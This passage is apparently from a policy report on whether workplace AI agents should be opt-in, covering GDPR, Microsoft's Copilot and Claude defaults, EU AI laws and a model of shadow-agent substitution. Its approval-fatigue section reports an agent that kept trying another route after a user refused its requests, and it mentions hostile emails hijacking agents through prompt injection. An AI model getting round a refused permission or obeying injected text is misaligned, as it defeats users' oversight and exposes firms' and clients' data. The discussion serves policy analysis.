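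A simple count of failures would also mislead, because firms see more of what approved agents do. If a dot in the firm's ChatGPT workspace emailed a payslip to the wrong person, the administrator could find the message in the logs. If the clerk's own agent did the same, she might apologise to the recipient, delete the email and tell nobody.

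## What does the law require of default settings?

European data protection law requires firms to limit, by default, the personal data they process. It doesn't require vendors to ship AI features switched off, and it makes the employer responsible for most default settings even when the vendor chose them. Newer EU laws put more duties on software makers, but those duties cover security and certain high-risk uses of AI, and most don't apply until December 2027.

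### What a firm must limit

The main rule is in Article 25(2) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process people's data. By default, the controller may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, how it uses and how long it keeps the data, and who can access them.

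When the accountancy firm keeps payroll records in Microsoft 365, the firm is the controller and Microsoft is mostly a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. Article 25 doesn't directly address processors or software makers, as *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) makes clear. The guidelines come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators.

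The EDPB expects a firm that buys ready-made software to assess its risks and switch off any function that has no legal basis or doesn't fit the firm's purposes. The firm should do this when it chooses the software and keep checking afterwards, including on its processors' work. Small firms have the same duty as large ones. A firm may pick the cheaper of two effective measures, but it can't use cost as a reason to do nothing. It shouldn't choose a vendor whose products don't support compliance, because regulators will hold the firm accountable and can fine it or ban the processing.

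In theory, this comes close to an opt-in rule inside each firm. When Microsoft turns on Copilot in SharePoint, the accountancy firm should work out what it wants the feature for, check whose data it can reach, and turn it off if nobody can justify using it. But Microsoft turns the feature on whether or not the firm has made that assessment. If the administrator misses the notice, the firm could be in breach of Article 25 even though nobody there took any action.

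Article 25(2) is less useful against an agent that takes the wrong action. Processing includes altering, sending and deleting data, so the rule covers some of what agents do. However, it requires the processing to be necessary, not that a person approve it. If the firm wants an agent to answer payroll questions, the agent may need to read a pay record and email the employee. Both steps can pass the necessity test, but the agent can still email the wrong employee.

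Article 25(2) would have little bearing on failures that involve hardly any personal data, as when an agent might pay a supplier twice or wipe a workbook of company figures. The GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data secure could justify making an agent ask before it sends anything, but the firm would have to reach that conclusion itself.

The rule fits one kind of failure well, the public exposure of personal data. By default, a controller must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention, and the EDPB applies this to the open internet and search engines. If a leak like Grok Build's exposed clients' personal details, the firm would probably have broken this rule, even if the toolmaker's default caused the leak.

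### When doing nothing counts as an instruction

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor needs a contract with the controller and may process personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. This could be read as barring a vendor from switching on a feature that nobody at the firm requested.

The April 2025 edition of Microsoft's data protection contract (Microsoft, 2025) treats the customer's "use and configuration of features" as part of the customer's instructions to Microsoft, along with the agreement and the product documentation. This is practical because administrators don't have to write to Microsoft each time they change a setting. But a setting the firm never touched can then look like its instruction. For example, if Microsoft turns Copilot on by default while the administrator is on holiday, the tenant's configuration will show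 it as on even though nobody at the firm chose it.

It isn't clear that a regulator would accept this. Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats a processor as a controller if it breaches the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing. A vendor that turns on an agent across thousands of firms has arguably decided part of the means, although employees still decide what to ask the agent to do. Microsoft could reply that the contract allows it to keep its products up to date and improve productivity, and that customers can turn the feature off.

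PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that Austria's data protection authority ordered Microsoft in February 2026 to stop tracking schoolchildren, after finding that Microsoft's American company controlled how the product was developed and implemented. PPC Land takes the decision as a reminder that customers are accountable for what happens in Microsoft's supply chain. It seems at least as good a sign that regulators may hold a vendor responsible for its own choices.

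When the payroll clerk uses an outside agent, the firm probably remains the controller of the client data in her mailbox, but it has no contract with the agent's maker and has given it no instructions. So the law applies to shadow agents, and the firm may be breaking it without knowing. Article 25 gives the firm no practical way to stop her, though, because the relevant default is in a product the firm never bought.

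### Objecting to a new subprocessor

Article 28(2) requires a processor to get the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. This authorisation can be specific or general. If it is specific, the controller approves each new company, so the arrangement is opt-in. If it is general, the controller agrees in advance that the processor may add companies, but the processor must announce each intended change and give the controller a chance to object.

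General authorisation works as an opt-out because the change goes ahead if the firm stays silent. The GDPR allows a firm to insist on specific authorisation, but a 200-person accountancy firm is unlikely to persuade Microsoft to ask its permission each time. Article 28(2) also sets no notice period for the processor, so this depends on the contract.

Microsoft used to give six months' notice of most new subprocessors. On 22 May 2026, it cut the notice to 30 days for those that support AI functions, but customers can disable such a subprocessor "until at least 6 months after notice". The words "at least" make six months the minimum, although PPC Land reads the right as expiring after six months.

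Suppose Microsoft gave notice of a new AI subprocessor on 1 October. It could start sending the firm's data to that subprocessor on 31 October unless the firm's administrator disabled it. The administrator could keep the subprocessor disabled until at least 1 April. After that, Microsoft could remove the option to disable it, and the firm's contractual remedy would be to cancel the affected subscription without penalty. The firm would have to give notice of cancellation before the relevant notice period ended.

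If the product is part of a suite, cancellation covers the whole suite. A firm that cancels because it objects to one AI company might have to give up its email, documents and Teams too. This makes the right to disable a subprocessor much more useful than the right to cancel.

The shorter notice period weakened a commitment that a regulator had recently negotiated. In November 2025, after three years of talks about seven deficiencies, the data protection commissioner for the German state of Hesse concluded that Microsoft 365 could operate within the GDPR. One deficiency was inadequate notice of new subprocessors, which Microsoft addressed partly by committing to six months' notice for most vendors. Its separate 30-day period for AI companies followed about six months later. Microsoft (2026) has since issued a November edition of the contract, so firms should check that edition before relying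 on either period.

Microsoft's July message about OpenAI's infrastructure gave 15 days' notice. If that was the first notice, it fell short of the 30 days that the May contract requires. But Microsoft may have listed OpenAI as a subprocessor earlier, in which case the message only announced when the setting would change.

Article 28(2) covers which companies process the data, not what the software can do. A vendor that adds an agent and runs it entirely on its own systems may not need a new subprocessor. If it doesn't, the firm has no right to object under this rule, even if the agent can edit every document its user can open.

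### Anthropic's models in Copilot

Microsoft's treatment of Anthropic's Claude models is an example of these rules in practice. In September 2025, Microsoft offered Claude in parts of Copilot to firms that opted in. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that Microsoft's usual data protection contract didn't apply then, so firms had to accept Anthropic's terms instead.

Microsoft's *Coming Soon* (2026), a notice to administrators, describes how Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, which brought Claude under Microsoft's contract. The new default, with Claude switched on, took effect on 7 January 2026. Claude stayed off by default in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), and firms there that had opted in under the old terms had to opt in again.

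Microsoft then introduced a second setting for the same region. Microsoft's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026), dated 3 April, covers European tenants that had not switched on the main setting. Claude would become available to them in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May, and in Word in the summer, unless their administrators changed the new setting. Tenants that had already switched on the main setting saw no change.

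| Date | What changed | EU, EFTA and UK | Most other commercial tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude offered under Anthropic's terms | Off until the firm opts in | Off until the firm opts in |
| 7 January 2026 | Anthropic becomes a subprocessor | Off; earlier opt-ins need renewing | On |
| 4 May 2026 | Separate setting for Claude in Office apps | On where the main setting was off | Not affected |
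| Mid to late May 2026 | Claude available for editing in Word | Off | On |
| 9 December 2026, as planned | Main default changes in Europe | On where the firm has made no selection | Already on |

The notices are hard to reconcile. The one from earlier in April described a default-on setting that would soon include Word. On 30 April, however, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that Claude would be off by default in Europe when people edited Word documents with Copilot. An administrator who read only one notice could easily have misunderstood the default.

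Microsoft's instructions also don't make clear whether the second setting worked by itself. Microsoft says Claude is unavailable in a tenant that hasn't enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. The Spanish IT company Everywan concludes in *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* that the main setting appears to control the second one. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Anthropic models and compliance impact in the EU* likewise describes the second setting as applying once a firm has enabled Anthropic.

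But Microsoft also says the second setting can't be changed when the main one is on for all users or for named groups, so the second setting would have been pointless if it did nothing while the main one was off. It more likely allowed Claude in a few Office apps at firms that hadn't allowed it elsewhere, as the April notice says.

Microsoft's plans for 9 December support this reading. ChangePilot reports that Microsoft will retire the apps-only option that day, and this option may be the April setting. If so, some of the firms due to move to "All users" never chose the apps-only option. Microsoft put them on it by default in May and would now use it as the starting point for full access.

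### Why Europe was different

The GDPR doesn't seem to have required Microsoft to leave Claude off in Europe. Microsoft's contract already allows it to transfer European customers' data to the United States under standard data-protection terms. Microsoft also turned on the second setting in the same countries four months later, and it now plans to change the main default there. Microsoft would be unlikely to make either change by notifying administrators if the law prohibited it.

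Data location is a better explanation. Microsoft promises many European customers that it will store and process their data within the EU and EFTA, which it calls the EU Data Boundary. It says Claude is outside that boundary. Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, explains that data sent to Claude leave Microsoft's Azure cloud for servers that Anthropic uses in Amazon and Google data centres, mainly in the United States. Everywan points out that the boundary is a contractual commitment with exceptions, not a law.

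Location doesn't explain everything, because the boundary doesn't include the UK. Microsoft has also made separate promises to process some customers' data in their own country, which may account for some British tenants. Microsoft may also have found it simpler to treat the UK like the EU, since their data protection laws are so similar. The second setting sent data outside the boundary unless firms opted out, even in the EU, so Microsoft didn't treat its promise as ruling out such a default.

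Microsoft also had a commercial reason to change the European default. Berry reports that Copilot Cowork and the AI agent in SharePoint depend on Claude and don't work in tenants where Anthropic is off, so every European firm that left the main setting unchanged was missing products that Microsoft wanted people to use. But switching everything on in January might have annoyed European customers and regulators, whom Microsoft had only just reassured about its contracts. Capacity may have mattered too, since Microsoft made the May default depend on how much Anthropic could supply.

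Microsoft keeps a third group of Claude models, "Preview models with Data Retention", off by default everywhere, including in the United States. For these models, Anthropic stores customers' data and works under its own terms, not as Microsoft's subprocessor. Everywan, citing Microsoft's documentation, names Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as examples and says Anthropic keeps most prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. American firms got an opt-in default without the GDPR, because using these models meant accepting a different contract.

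The January split therefore probably had more to do with Microsoft's promises about where data go than with a legal ban. The law still mattered indirectly, because European firms are responsible for their data transfers and so are more likely to value those promises. But a vendor can change its promises, or decide that a notice is enough, much faster than a legislature can change the law.

### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

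The EU's AI Act has no general rule that AI features must be off until a customer agrees. Its strictest duties for workplace software apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or evaluating employees. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight and tell workers before using such a system on them.

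These duties aren't yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

An agent that answers payroll questions wouldn't normally be high-risk, even if it could email every client. But if the accountancy firm used a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it might take on some of the duties of the system's maker, because it would have given the agent a high-risk purpose that the maker hadn't intended. The Act regulates what a firm uses AI for, but an agent that is on by default is often running before the firm has decided how to use it.

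The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to give products with digital elements, including software, a "secure by default configuration". A maker can agree on a different configuration with a business customer only for a tailor-made product. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

Whether this will affect AI agents depends partly on where they run. The Act covers software that people install and the remote processing it needs to work, but generally not a stand-alone cloud service. Muse's Mac app therefore seems more likely to be covered than a dot that an employee uses through a website. Products on the market before December 2027 are covered only if their makers later modify them substantially, and adding an agent to an old program might count as a substantial modification.

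An agent may also count as secure while switched on by default, but the Act's wording doesn't settle which safeguards it would need. A maker could argue that running the agent in isolation and fixing flaws quickly is enough. A regulator could reply that an agent which reads strangers' emails and sends messages without asking is too easy to hijack through prompt injection. Requiring approval before sending would then be a sensible secure default, and the agent could still be available to everyone.

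### Works councils in Germany

German employees may already have something close to an opt-in right. The Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect, a say when an employer introduces technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. An AI assistant that logs each employee's requests could easily qualify.

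If it does, the employer needs the works council's agreement or a decision from a conciliation board before introducing the assistant. A vendor that switches it on by default can immediately put the employer in breach. The employer then has a strong reason to turn the feature off while it negotiates. But this requirement applies only where employees have set up a works council, and many small firms don't have one.

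The law also has a gap that matters for shadow AI. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts. The employer couldn't monitor what they did there, so the works council had no right to block the arrangement. A firm may need the council's agreement for its own AI tool, which keeps logs that an administrator can check, but not for private accounts that nobody at the firm can supervise.

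### Britain, the United States and bundling cases

The UK's version of the GDPR keeps Article 25, so a British accountancy firm has much the same duty as one in Dublin to limit personal data by default. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act don't apply when the British firm uses software only within the UK, though it may benefit if vendors ship the same settings across Europe.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 25. Firms rely more on contracts, state privacy laws and rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in February 2024 it warned companies against quietly changing their terms to use customers' data for AI. A vendor that clearly announces a default-on feature and lets customers turn it off is much less exposed to that kind of complaint.

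Consumer law can also apply to how a vendor sells a bundled AI feature. In October 2025, Australia's competition and consumer regulator sued Microsoft over Copilot in its Personal and Family subscriptions. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning that they could stay on a cheaper "Classic" plan without Copilot. The price of the annual Personal plan had risen about 46%, from A$109 to A$159.

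That case is about hiding a choice from households. A business customer who received a clear notice two weeks before a free feature appeared would have a different and probably weaker complaint. The regulator argued that Microsoft should have told customers they could keep the old product at the old price, not that Copilot should have been off until people asked for it.

Competition authorities look at whether bundling gives a vendor an unfair advantage over its rivals. In July 2025, Italy's authority opened an investigation into Meta for adding its AI assistant to WhatsApp without users asking for it. The case resembles the problem of default-on features inside firms, but WhatsApp is mainly a consumer product, and the authority was concerned that Meta might be steering users away from other assistants.

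In September 2025, the European Commission resolved an older dispute over Microsoft Teams by accepting Microsoft's commitment to sell versions of its office suites without Teams at a lower price. A similar remedy for Copilot would let the accountancy firm buy Outlook and Word without the chatbot. But firms that kept buying the full suite could still find new AI features switched on, because the remedy would not change Microsoft's default settings.

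## Would an opt-in mandate reduce exposure to agent failures?

An opt-in mandate would reduce firms' exposure if most employees who lost an agent went without one, but would increase it if enough of them switched to riskier, unapproved agents. Nobody has measured how much riskier those agents are, and the evidence on how many employees would switch is indirect. Limiting what agents may do without approval looks more promising than regulating who turns them on, provided it doesn't rely on people reading hundreds of approval requests.

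### Four ways to write the rule

A California bill introduced in February comes fairly close to an opt-in mandate. It would require operating systems and apps to start with their most protective privacy settings and get the user's explicit consent before changing them (BillTrack50, 2026). The bill covers privacy settings, not AI features as such, and it protects individual users, whereas an administrator controls many workplace settings. A mandate for workplace AI would have to specify who must agree and to what.

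| Design | Who has to act | Routes it reaches | Failures it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in by the administrator | One person at each firm | Vendor activation | All kinds, at firms that leave the feature off |
| Opt-in by each employee | Everyone who wants the feature | Vendor activation | All kinds, but only from the agents of people who decline |
| Opt-in for each permission or kind of action | An administrator or employee, separately for reading mail, sending it and so on | Vendor activation and purchase; also employee connection, if the rule covers every company that makes agents | Mistaken or hijacked actions, but few flaws in the vendor's own systems |
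| Default-on after a long notice period | An administrator who objects | Vendor activation | All kinds, at firms that use the time to refuse |

Requiring employees to opt in would make little difference to dots, because each employee already has to create one. It would matter more for Copilot Chat, which most eligible staff can use without setting it up. But an employee who declines is still exposed if a colleague opts in, because a hostile email that hijacks the colleague's agent can make it leak files that the whole team shares.

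The permission design can cover more agents than the other designs. The payroll clerk connected her mailbox agent herself, so a rule requiring her consent to switch it on would change nothing. A rule that every agent must start without the power to send email would apply to hers too. Some vendors could build this without much difficulty, since Axios reports that Muse already lets people limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Rules for vendors would do little about the junior auditor's home-made invoice program.

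Requiring administrators to opt in probably would not have prevented any of the four incidents described earlier, but requiring agents to ask before posting might have stopped two of them, Shane Mac's and Meta's.

A long notice period is the mildest design, and does nothing for a firm where nobody reads the notices.

### When exposure falls

Suppose *N* people work at the firms a mandate covers, and the share who run an embedded agent falls from *a* to *b*. The expected loss per user is *h* for an embedded agent and *k* for a shadow agent. A share *s* of the people who stop running an embedded agent switch to a shadow agent.

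The mandate removes expected losses of *N*(*a* − *b*)*h* from embedded agents, but substitution adds *N*(*a* − *b*)*sk*. Exposure therefore falls by:

*N*(*a* − *b*)(*h* − *sk*)

An opt-in mandate reduces exposure to agent failures only if the share of people who switch to an unapproved agent after losing the embedded one is smaller than the embedded agent's risk divided by the unapproved agent's risk. If an unapproved agent is three times as risky as an embedded one, the mandate helps only when fewer than a third of the people who lose the feature switch.

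For example, take 10,000 workers and the earlier illustrative shares of 30% under default-on and 12% under opt-in. Let *h* be 1 and *k* be 3, and suppose that another 10% of workers already use shadow agents and would keep using them under opt-in. Exposure under default-on is 6,000, half from the 3,000 embedded users and half from the 1,000 shadow users.

| Share who substitute (*s*) | Embedded users | Shadow users | Exposure | Change |
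|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 4,200 | −30% |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 1,360 | 5,280 | −12% |
| One third | 1,200 | 1,600 | 6,000 | None |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 1,900 | 6,900 | +15% |

The strength of the default doesn't affect the break-even point, because *a* and *b* don't appear in *h*/*k*. A stronger default only makes the mandate's effect larger, whether good or bad. If the two shares move closer over a year, to 24% and 20%, the mandate reduces exposure by just 3% when *s* is 0.2.

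Nobody has measured the two shares, the number of existing shadow users, the two expected losses or the rate of substitution for a workplace agent. The nearest figures for the ratio of *k* to *h* are IBM's breach costs, which differed by 4% between breaches involving shadow AI and attacks on the organisation's AI. If *k* and *h* differed by the same amount, the mandate would help unless at least 96% of people substituted. But IBM's figures are costs per breach, not per user, so they leave out how often each kind of agent fails.

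Approved agents could also increase shadow use instead of replacing it, if they make some people want more powerful agents. Keeping the approved agent off would then reduce shadow use as well.

### What people did when they lost access to AI

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make someone appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's relative 100-point scale on the first working day of the block. Use of Tor bridges, a hard-to-block way into an anonymity network, was about 9% higher that week. Some people clearly looked for a way round the block, but neither figure shows what share of ChatGPT's users found one.

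That version also reported that software releases by developers with an organisational affiliation roughly halved for two days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced it, with a larger sample of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site. It found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days, and a small increase among less experienced users. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their networks and devices, so people may have used these tools mainly at home or on private devices, where employers can see the least.

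A longer study suggests that many developers did go without the blocked tool. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole block and compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4%, and by 15.2% among those newest to GitHub. Such a drop would be hard to explain if nearly everyone had quickly found a replacement.

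Bonabi and colleagues found no evidence of a large switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available. If developers had switched, output should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot supported. It fell 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in the others, but chance could easily explain the gap. Copilot cost money, and Google's and Anthropic's chatbots hadn't yet launched in Europe. An employee who loses an agent today has many more alternatives, so switching would probably be more common.

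People also get around country-wide restrictions that last longer. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to spot words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", in scientific abstracts. They estimated that use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Most of the papers from those countries came from China, where scientists may have had a particular need for help with English. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. This is good evidence that the restrictions didn't stop scientists from using ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that they made anyone more likely to use it.

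Bans inside companies are closer to the case of the payroll clerk. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used AI at companies that prohibited it, including three who used it on their personal laptops. These workers gain more than most from AI, so their behavior doesn't indicate how many others would do the same. But it does show that banned use can move to personal devices, which the company can't monitor.

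Samsung's experience counts in favour of restricting access. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Samsung lifted an initial ban on ChatGPT and then found that three engineers had entered sensitive information. Canale and Soulis report that Samsung later banned generative AI tools for its staff. Keeping the first ban would have prevented the leaks, unless those engineers would have used ChatGPT anyway. Canale and Soulis also cite a model in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline policy, but that result depends on assumptions about how people behave, which is the point in dispute.

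The closest thing to a direct figure for *s* comes from a survey by the advisory firm EisnerAmper. Tech.co's *Study* reports that 28% of employees who use AI at work say they would continue even if their employer prohibited it. If 28% of people who lost the embedded agent substituted, exposure in the example would fall by 5%. If shadow agents were four times as risky instead of three, exposure would instead rise by 3%. But people may not do what they tell a survey, and the question was about AI in general. Turning an agent off by default is also a weaker signal than a ban. The clerk may never learn that the firm's agent exists, and nobody has told her not to use another.

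In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 across 11 occupations, including accountants and office clerks. Only about 6% had employers that explicitly prohibited chatbots. Where the employer neither banned nor promoted them, 41% of workers had used one for work, compared with 57% where the employer supplied a chatbot without encouragement or training.

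These two figures don't determine *s*, because the 57% includes people who used outside chatbots. If all of them used only the employer's chatbot, removing it would lead 41 of every 57 to switch to an outside one, and *s* would be 72%. If instead 33% of the workforce used only outside chatbots and 24% used the employer's, removing the employer's would raise outside use by 8 points. Then *s* would be a third (8 ÷ 24), which is the break-even point in the example.

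Daily use matters more for exposure, and the figures for it are more favourable to a mandate. Where the employer did nothing, 7% of workers used chatbots daily, compared with 28% where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it. At those rates, at most a quarter of the daily users in the second group would carry on daily without the employer's support, even if all of them relied on the employer's chatbot. But this comparison removes encouragement and training as well as the tool, and the workers and firms may differ in other ways.

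Measuring substitution directly would be better. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which firms gave some workers Microsoft's Copilot and researchers tracked how much they used it. The same design would work for an agent if researchers also counted the outside agents each group used.

### When averages mislead

The formula uses the average expected loss for every user, but the people who miss an agent most are likely to be those who delegated the most to it. Suppose 20% of the 1,800 people who lose the feature are heavy users with an expected loss of 3 each, and the other 80% are light users with an expected loss of 0.5 each. Their average is still 1 (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5). Shadow agents again triple each person's expected loss.

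If 80% of heavy users substitute but only 5% of light users do, the overall substitution rate *s* is 0.2. At that rate, the mandate would reduce exposure by 12% if the people who substituted were average users. Because heavy users are more likely to substitute, the mandate removes 1,800 of expected loss but substitution adds 2,700, so exposure rises by 15%. A low substitution rate is therefore not enough to show that a mandate works, because the result also depends on who substitutes.

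An administrator who deliberately turns an agent on may also limit which files it can reach, which would make the mandate more effective. If that reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.7 for each of the remaining 1,200 embedded users, the break-even point rises from a third to 40%. It is also 40% if the firms that opt in were already careful and the mandate did not change their settings, because the people who lose the agent would then work at less careful firms, where it was riskier than average.

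Expected loss also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. Suppose a flaw in a default-on agent has a 1% chance each year of affecting all 100 firms that have it. If those firms instead used 100 unrelated agents, each with a 1% chance of failing, the average would still be one affected firm a year. But only the shared flaw could realistically affect all 100 firms at once, which would be much worse for an insurer, or for clients who deal with several of them. An opt-in mandate would reduce the number of firms affected by such a flaw.

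Unapproved agents can share a flaw too, so a mandate that pushed people towards one popular outside agent, such as Muse, would only shift the concentration of risk to that agent. A vendor can also fix a shared flaw for all its users at once.

### Approval fatigue

Making agents ask permission before they act prevents failures only if somebody considers the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless.

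Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request showed each tester a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Human review added almost nothing to auto mode, because the testers caught only six commands that it had allowed.

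The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so an employee might be more careful with the firm's real ledger. Anthropic was also arguing for interrupting users less. Still, other evidence suggests that scrutiny declines with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve, and they also reviewed the code less carefully. Some may have learned that the agent was reliable, but the paper finds that habit better fits the pattern of their comments.

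Many people turn off approval requests. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the request hadn't made clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust.

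Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One practitioner in that study turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying another way. Similarly, if a payroll clerk refuses to let an agent email a client, it may post the message in a shared channel instead. So a permission rule should cover the result, such as sending client data outside the firm, and not just one tool for doing it.

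In this example, constant approval requests might achieve little. If people caught 13.6% of failures among the 3,000 embedded users, exposure would fall by 408, or 7%. At the late-session rate of 5%, it would fall by 2.5%. An automated check that caught 89% would cut exposure by 45%, and users would keep the agent, so they wouldn't need a substitute. The 45% figure is too optimistic, because an email to the wrong client is harder to recognise than an obviously destructive command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated systems missed some actions that an ambiguous request had not authorised.

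Automation also takes some control away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users' only alternative to constant permission requests was often an AI reviewer they had little or no control over.

It seems better to ask users for approval rarely, and about things they can judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans are probably just unhelpful, but people evidently read them. Limiting where an agent can work also reduces the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks for permission 84% less often when it can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer.

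A mandate could require that a few agent powers, such as emailing people outside the firm, making payments or permanently deleting files, stay off until someone deliberately enables them. Nobody has to monitor a power while it is off, so the protection doesn't weaken when people get tired of checking.

### Vendors' prompts and bundles

Anthropic's rollout of auto mode shows how a vendor might persuade customers to opt in. The company announced on 7 August that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default from 14 August. People who had chosen a different default might get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode may well be safer than what it replaced, but a vendor could use a similar prompt for a feature that is no safer than the one it replaces.

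Every successful prompt to opt in raises *b*. If vendors persuaded enough firms and employees to double it from 12% to 24%, the example's 12% fall in exposure would shrink to 4%. That would be a failure if administrators clicked "Turn on" to get rid of a message, but not if the people who agreed had thought about it.

Software updates can also reverse a user's choice. According to a California Legislature analysis of the privacy bill, Apple's iOS 17 update switched some privacy options back on after users had turned them off. The bill's ban on changing settings without explicit consent is meant to prevent this. An opt-in mandate for AI would need the same protection. It would also have to require new consent when an agent gains a new power, such as sending email, even if the firm had already agreed to use the agent.

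Bundling is harder to prevent. A vendor could ask for one consent that covers both a useful search tool and an agent that edits files. Requiring separate consent for each capability would stop this. The vendor could also make the search tool depend on the agent. The law could require the rest of the product to keep working after a refusal, but regulators would then have to decide which features really depend on each other, and vendors are better placed to know that.

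### Lost productivity

Exposure counts only what goes wrong. People who lose an agent also lose what it did for them, unless they find a substitute. If the agent is worth *v* to each user, in the same units as the expected loss, a mandate is worth having only if:

*h* − *sk* > (1 − *s*)*v*

When *h* is 1, *k* is 3 and *s* is 0.2, a mandate has a net benefit only if *v* is below 0.5. This means that the average person who loses the agent was getting less than half as much from it as its expected loss. If shadow agents are at least as risky as embedded ones, a mandate can't have a net benefit when the people who lose the agent were getting more from it than its expected loss.

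That test is demanding but not impossible to meet. The benefits and losses may fall on different people, as when a clerk saves an hour but a client's salary details go to a stranger. A firm that values the agent highly can still opt in, so the people who lose it may be those who would have gained least.

The evidence on how much they would lose is mixed. Italy's 2023 block of a chatbot reduced developers' productivity by several per cent, but mostly among newcomers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that using chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024, and could rule out average effects above 2%. Workers may still have produced more or better work in the same hours. Current agents can do far more than those chatbots, but less than advertised. Lorica describes a nine-day experiment in which four agents monitored six websites for new items, and none found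 much more than half.

A permission rule has a smaller downside under this test. Someone whose agent can draft messages but not send them keeps most of its value, and the firm avoids the failures that are hardest to undo.

### Small firms without IT staff

A common worry is that small firms would never get round to opting in, whereas a bank's IT department might assess a new agent within a week. Humlum and Vestergaard found that larger firms were more likely to buy business versions of chatbots, so small firms may already get less support. Tech.co reports that only 36% of companies in the EisnerAmper survey had any AI policy.

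Yet a mandate may do the most good at these firms. If nobody at the accountancy firm limits an embedded agent's access or reads its logs, the agent's safety advantage over a shadow agent is smaller. If the shadow agent were only 1.2 times as risky, the mandate would reduce exposure unless more than 83% of the people affected switched to shadow agents. At the bank, the difference in risk may be large, but the IT department would decide whether to enable the agent whatever the default, so the mandate would change little.

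Some difference would remain even at a firm that never looks, because its vendor contract and the vendor's records could still help after a failure.

It is unclear whether staff at small firms would be more or less likely than those at large firms to substitute unapproved AI for features that are switched off. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a PagerDuty survey in which 60% of office workers at organisations with fewer than 1,500 people had used AI they thought their employer prohibited, compared with 72% at larger ones. But the survey covered only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so even its smaller organisations are very different from a 200-person accountancy firm.

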